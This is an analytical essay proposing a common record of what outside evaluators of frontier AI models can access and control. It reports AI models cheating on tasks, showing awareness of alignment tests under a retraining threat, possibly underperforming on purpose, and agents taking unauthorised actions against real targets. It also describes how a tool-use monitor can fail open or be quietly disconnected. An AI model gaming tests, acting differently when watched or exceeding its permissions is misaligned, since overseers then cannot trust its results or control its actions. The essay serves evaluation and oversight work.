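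Other documents deal with the evaluator's side. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the government network whose joint tests included Kenya's institute, published its *Best Practice* guidance. It advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, settings and state of the safeguards behind each result. The guidance covers automated capability tests but not red-teaming, tests of agents or tests of how a model tends to behave, three areas where evaluators have had some of their worst problems.

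In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that a report state the claim under test, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks on the result's validity. The claim matters because testing whether a model can do something requires a different set-up from testing whether its safeguards hold. OpenAI would allow exceptions for "any security or confidentiality concerns", which could cover nearly all of these details.

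OpenAI's principles for assessors followed in September. As Constantin reported, they define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, stated with its conditions, assumptions and limits. A "safety case" combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI wants assessors to judge whether the evidence in its safety cases holds up, whether staff followed the conditions, and whether training rewards deception. It also wants them to test its safeguards with grey-box access. These tasks are useful, but OpenAI reserves the right to request redactions, and because it writes the claims, it also decides where assessors start looking.

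The Frontier Model Forum likewise sorts assessments by purpose. An outsider may confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Someone repeating a test needs a nearly identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules, while someone trying new methods needs more time with the model. The Forum wants assessors to get only the information they need. This is sensible for security, but it is a poor rule if the developer alone decides what they need.

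Brundage and colleagues rate audits by how much confidence they deserve rather than how much access the auditor had. On their scale, AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

A common standard could borrow from all of these, but an outsider would have to be able to tell from the records of a session whether the developer had met each requirement.

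### Identifying the system under test

**Model identity and version.** A finding can be attributed to the wrong model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. A result from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during the 20 business days before release, so longer tests make this problem worse.

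A standard could require every response to include an exact version number and a hash of the model's weights. The developer would have to announce any change within one working day and, at launch, state whether the released model's hash matches that of a tested version. A mismatch wouldn't show how much had changed, so the developer would also have to describe the change.

**State of the safeguards.** "Safeguards off" can mean that the developer switched off the classifiers, removed the refusal training, or both. The record should list each layer separately, along with the system prompt and any weaker model that takes over refused requests. It should also rule out hidden interventions, such as the one Anthropic originally planned for people using Fable 5 to develop AI.

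To check the entry, the developer and the tester could agree on 100 prompts that the classifiers normally block. Nearly all of them should return a classifier's refusal label when the classifiers are on, and none should when they are off. This check wouldn't detect a hidden safeguard that weakens answers without refusing, so the developer would have to vouch that there isn't one.

### What the tester can see and control

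**Visible reasoning.** The record should state whether the tester gets the raw chain of thought, a summary or nothing. In an example from OpenAI's playbook, Apollo put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead the company to retrain it or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness that this was an alignment test, compared with 0% in versions without the threat. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to doubt the reassuring result.

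If the entry is "raw", the endpoint could report the number of reasoning tokens, and the tester could compare that number with the length of the text received. A large gap would show that the text is a summary. A matching count is weaker evidence that the text is raw, because the developer supplies the count too.

**Sampling controls.** Testers need to know the temperature, the reasoning effort and the maximum length of an answer. An endpoint should apply the setting a tester requests or return an error, rather than silently substitute another. A standard should not require identical answers to identical prompts, because even an unchanged model's answers vary. The developer could publish how often the endpoint's answers to a repeated prompt agree, and testers could check that figure.

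**Scores and internals.** The record should describe each feature in detail, so that a researcher doesn't plan a study around log-probabilities, for example, and then find that they don't work. For log-probabilities, this means listing how many alternatives the server returns and whether it can score text the tester supplies. For fine-tuning, it means listing whether the provider filters the training files. For activations, it means listing which layers the tester can read and whether the tester can change the activations.

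Testers should also check that the reported probabilities describe the model that is answering. If the endpoint reports a probability of 0.4 that an answer begins with "Yes", about 400 of 1,000 sampled answers should begin that way, and chance alone would usually keep the count between 370 and 430. A count of 520 would mean that the probabilities and the answers come from different models or settings.

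### Capacity, time and records

**Throughput.** OpenAI's playbook cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. On an endpoint limited to 100,000 tokens a minute, twenty attempts at 100 million tokens each would take almost 14 days of continuous running, compared with about a day and a half at 10 million. An evaluator short of time would be tempted to use the smaller budget and would underestimate the model's capabilities.

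The standard should specify a minimum number of tokens per minute and of simultaneous requests, as measured by the evaluator's own software. If the endpoint fails or falls below either minimum, the developer should extend the test by the time lost. Both sides can verify the lost time from the request timestamps, and the extension gives the developer an incentive to keep the endpoint running.

**Data retention.** The record should state what the developer stores, for how long, and which staff can read it. Outsiders can't observe deletion, but an evaluator can partly test for retention by mentioning an invented enzyme in a few prompts, keeping the name secret everywhere else, and asking the developer's next model about it. If the model can correctly identify the enzyme, the developer almost certainly trained it on the prompts. Failure to identify it doesn't rule out training, because the model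 may not have retained the information.

**Logs.** Evaluators need full transcripts to defend a result, while developers mainly need to know who used the endpoint and how much. Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators keep the model's inputs and outputs, the settings, and the records of any AI model that graded the answers. Even if the developer logs no text, the two sides' request and token totals should match at the end of a session. The evaluator could also give the developer a hash of the transcript. This would not reveal the questions in advance, but in a later dispute it would show whether anyone had edited the transcript.

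**Expiry.** The account should close on a stated date, and the findings should expire too. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding list the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when an important one changes. In SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, the finding that the model rarely refused lapsed when OpenAI supplied an updated variant. The conditions depend on the finding, since a new classifier makes an old jailbreak test out of date but doesn't affect a test of a helpful-only model's knowledge of viruses.

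### People, incidents and publication

**Authentication and vetting.** Vetting should keep out impostors without letting a developer use secret criteria to exclude critics. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive it. This is fair if the developer publishes its requirements. A testable rule would require the developer to decide on each application within, say, 15 working days and give a written reason for any refusal. It would also require the developer to tie each account to named people, using the security controls that developers and evaluators already discuss.

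**Incident reporting.** During UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5, agents took unauthorised actions against real targets. A standard should require each side to name a contact who is available throughout the test, let either side stop a run at once, and require acknowledgement of any serious report within 24 hours. If the developer discovers a fault in an endpoint, it should also tell every evaluator using that endpoint, since a routing error could spoil several studies. A short drill at the start would show whether the contacts respond. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) calls for common protocols for reporting incidents.

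**Publication rights and appeal.** A right to publish means little if the developer can review a paper indefinitely. The EU code normally limits delays to 30 business days, and a common standard could use the same limit and treat the developer's silence as consent. Redactions would need a reason from a fixed list, such as security or personal data, and the report would mark each one. Evaluators and rejected applicants should be able to appeal to someone who doesn't work for the developer and who must answer by a deadline. The protocols for OpenAI's embedded assessments already cover dispute resolution and disclosure periods, so such clauses wouldn't be entirely new to the company.

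### A sample session record

The table gives a complete record for an invented model and, as far as public information allows, fills in the same fields for two real arrangements: the alias that Anthropic gives testers in its bug bounty, and SecureBio's pre-release access to GPT-6.2 Astra. "Undocumented" marks a point with no clear public answer.

| Field | Complete record (invented) | Anthropic's bug-bounty alias | SecureBio's pre-release access to GPT-6.2 Astra |
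|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model X 4.1, with a hash of its weights in every response | Anthropic's latest, most advanced model; exact version undocumented | An early variant, then an updated one; hashes undocumented |
| Safeguards | Helpful-only weights, both classifiers off, no fallback model | Live classifiers on; no helpful-only version | Versions without the usual safeguards, with classifiers off, and with full safeguards |
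| Visible reasoning | Raw, with a token count | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Sampling controls | Temperature and reasoning effort; an error for any unsupported setting | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Scores and internals | 20 log-probabilities per token, scoring of supplied text, no activations | Black-box access; no log-probabilities | Undocumented |
| Throughput | 100,000 tokens a minute; lost time added at the end | Undocumented | Undocumented |
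| Data retention | No prompts or answers stored | Anthropic may use submissions indefinitely; storage of other prompts undocumented | Undocumented |
| Authentication and vetting | Four named staff with security keys; criteria published | Application, non-disclosure agreement and HackerOne email address | OpenAI's agreement; criteria undocumented |
| Logs | Developer keeps times and token counts; evaluator keeps transcripts | Anthropic's monitoring watches the tests; what it records is undocumented | Undocumented |
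| Expiry | Access ends June 30; findings lapse if the weights change | Undocumented | Access began October 26, 2026; end date undocumented |
| Incident reporting | Contacts on both sides; reply within 24 hours | Testers can report a universal jailbreak at any time; reply time undocumented | SecureBio reported a fault and OpenAI changed the model; deadlines undocumented |
| Publication and appeal | Review within 30 business days, listed grounds for redaction, outside appeal | No details without Anthropic's express permission; appeal undocumented | SecureBio published a report; its contract terms and any appeal are undocumented |

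Half the entries in SecureBio's column are blank. SecureBio presumably knew most of the answers, and OpenAI has published more about its contracts with evaluators than the table shows. But the published excerpts describe general terms, and a reader judging one result needs to know what applied to that test.

Developers would lose almost nothing by filling in most of the blanks. A competitor learns very little from the number of tokens an evaluator could use per minute or the date an account closed. The entries on scores and internals could be more sensitive if they revealed a weakness in the interface, and a developer could reasonably keep those entries in a confidential version of the record.

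### A record for a monitoring hook

A monitoring hook needs different fields, mainly to specify which events the monitor receives and whether it can stop them. Microsoft's Copilot Studio is a good test case because the company describes its interface in detail.

| Field | Entry for Copilot Studio | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Before an agent uses a tool | The customer assumes that the monitor also checks what the tool returns |
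| Identity | Codes for the agent, user, organisations and conversation; model version undocumented | Nobody can connect a rise in faults with a model update |
| Content | Recent conversation, earlier tool results, the agent's stated reason and planned values | The monitor can't tell a wrong recipient from the right one |
| Possible decisions | Allow or block the whole action | The customer expects the monitor to correct an action |
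| Time limit | One second | The customer plans for human approval that can't arrive in time |
| If the monitor fails | The action goes ahead by default; documents differ on whether administrators can change this | Agents act unchecked during an outage |
| Control | An administrator connects the monitor; a log of disconnections is undocumented | Somebody removes the monitor and nobody notices |
| Data retention | The security provider's own policy, possibly in another region | Private conversations stay with a company the users don't know |
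| Accuracy | Depends on the monitor; no common test | The customer can't estimate missed harms or false alarms |

A customer could test the first few entries by having an agent attempt 1,000 harmless, marked actions and counting how many reach the monitor. This wouldn't measure the monitor's accuracy on real harm, which requires hand-labelled examples of harmful actions.

### Would a standard age too quickly?

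A standard designed for the chatbots of 2023 would suit agents that use tools for hours poorly. OpenAI's playbook emphasises the harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and memory. On OpenAI's hacking tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts in context. A form with no space for the harness would not record this difference. Charnock and colleagues expect to revise their own levels as methods change.

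The list of fields should change much more slowly than the entries. Testers will need to know which model version answered their queries for as long as developers keep releasing new ones, whatever the models can do. The standard could keep a short permanent core and put technical details, such as the required number of log-probabilities, in an annex revised every six months.

Accepting "not available" in every field keeps the standard from going out of date, but it also lets a developer comply fully by offering nothing. Honest entries of this kind would still help readers, and a public record of refusals might embarrass a company into offering more. But somebody has to set minimums for at least a few fields, and those will go out of date. Version identity, the state of the safeguards, a deadline for publication and a route for appeals are good candidates because none of them depends on a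 particular kind of model.

### Would uniform access help attackers?

If every developer built the same research interface, a flaw in the shared software could expose several companies at once. A shared credential for evaluators would carry a similar risk. An impostor who fooled one vetting office could get helpful-only models from five developers. If each developer vetted evaluators itself, the other four would have a chance to catch the impostor.

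Developers can offer different access and still record it in the same format. Anthropic could offer no log-probabilities and OpenAI could offer 20, as long as both stated this in the same place. Charnock and colleagues also let companies mix access levels, such as deep access to the model with little information about its training data. A shared vetting office could confirm an evaluator's identity and security while each developer decided for itself whether to offer helpful-only models and access to internals.

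A published record could still help an attacker choose the weakest endpoint. That risk is a good reason to withhold a few details, but not the version number or the publication terms. Standard terms would also shorten negotiations, which would matter most to small teams without lawyers.

### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a third objection in its title and raises the question of how to ensure that companies' promised access produces useful results. The objection is right, because an evaluator could have every field in the record filled in perfectly and still run a bad test.

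According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers discounted successes that came from cheating. Better access alone wouldn't have corrected the estimate, because someone had to read the transcripts to identify the cheating.

Evaluators can also inflate a model's score by adjusting their prompts until it does well on the same questions they report. The International Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for such adjustments and keeping the rest unseen until the end. With 200 questions, an evaluator might adjust the prompts on 150 and report the result on the other 50. This avoids inflating the score but makes it less precise. A score of 60% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a serious test needs many more questions.

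A standard for access should therefore come with a standard for reports, and OpenAI's list of what a report should contain is a good draft. Access isn't itself evidence, but evaluators need it to gather some kinds of evidence. For example, they can't check whether a model deliberately underperformed if its reasoning was hidden. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need white-box access because models can recognise tests.

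An endpoint standard also could not cover everything that matters. Even a perfect session record for a finished model would not cover the company's earlier internal use of it, and this gap is part of Apollo Research's case for embedding evaluators. The record covers only one test, so it should not be taken as a certificate for the company.

Evidence can also go unused, as the Belfer Center's researchers suggested when they found no documented company response to most significant findings. A reporting standard could require the developer to publish a reply within 60 days that accepts the finding, disputes it, or explains what has changed. This wouldn't force a company to fix anything, but it would make it much easier to tell whether a fault remains or the company has fixed it without saying so.

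### Who could write and enforce it

The developers know their systems best and could adopt a shared format quickly. The Frontier Model Forum lists standard methods, accreditation for assessors and guidelines on access among the areas that need more work. But the developers would be writing the rules for their own inspection, and would probably settle on the access that all of them are already comfortable giving. Evaluators are biased toward generous requirements, because these would bring them more work and better data.

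OpenAI wants national and international standards that fit together, with the United States in the lead. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the company's testing with CAISI and UK AISI as a foundation for them. CAISI has the technical experience, but PBS News has described its staff's informal reports to the White House. An evaluator whose findings annoyed White House officials might therefore not want to rely on CAISI for an appeal.

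The international network would be a reasonable place to draft the record. It is less dependent on any one government, with ten members including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, and its guidance already contains several of the evaluator's fields. Its members would still have to agree on the harder parts, such as publication, and the network would be weak at enforcing the record because it has no power over developers.

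The EU has the strongest means of enforcement. The AI Office could treat a completed record as evidence that a company had given evaluators "appropriate" access, and ask the company about any blanks. This would need no new interface. Companies might still offer evaluators less generous terms for models they don't sell in Europe.

Accreditation would address the quality of the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund them. It contends that safety claims still rely entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This fairly describes most tests that need special access, but "entirely" is too strong because independent researchers test released models without asking the developers. An evaluator paid by a clearinghouse would risk less by publishing unfavorable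 results, though it would still need the developer to give it access to the endpoint.

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They warn that auditing could otherwise turn into a checkbox exercise. The non-profit could guard against this by repeating a sample of the tests itself.

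Neither body could compel a developer to take part, but large customers might be able to. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, with stricter requirements for areas such as health and defence. A health ministry could ask for the session records of any outside test that a supplier cites in its bid, and disregard the test if it was run on a different version from the one on sale.
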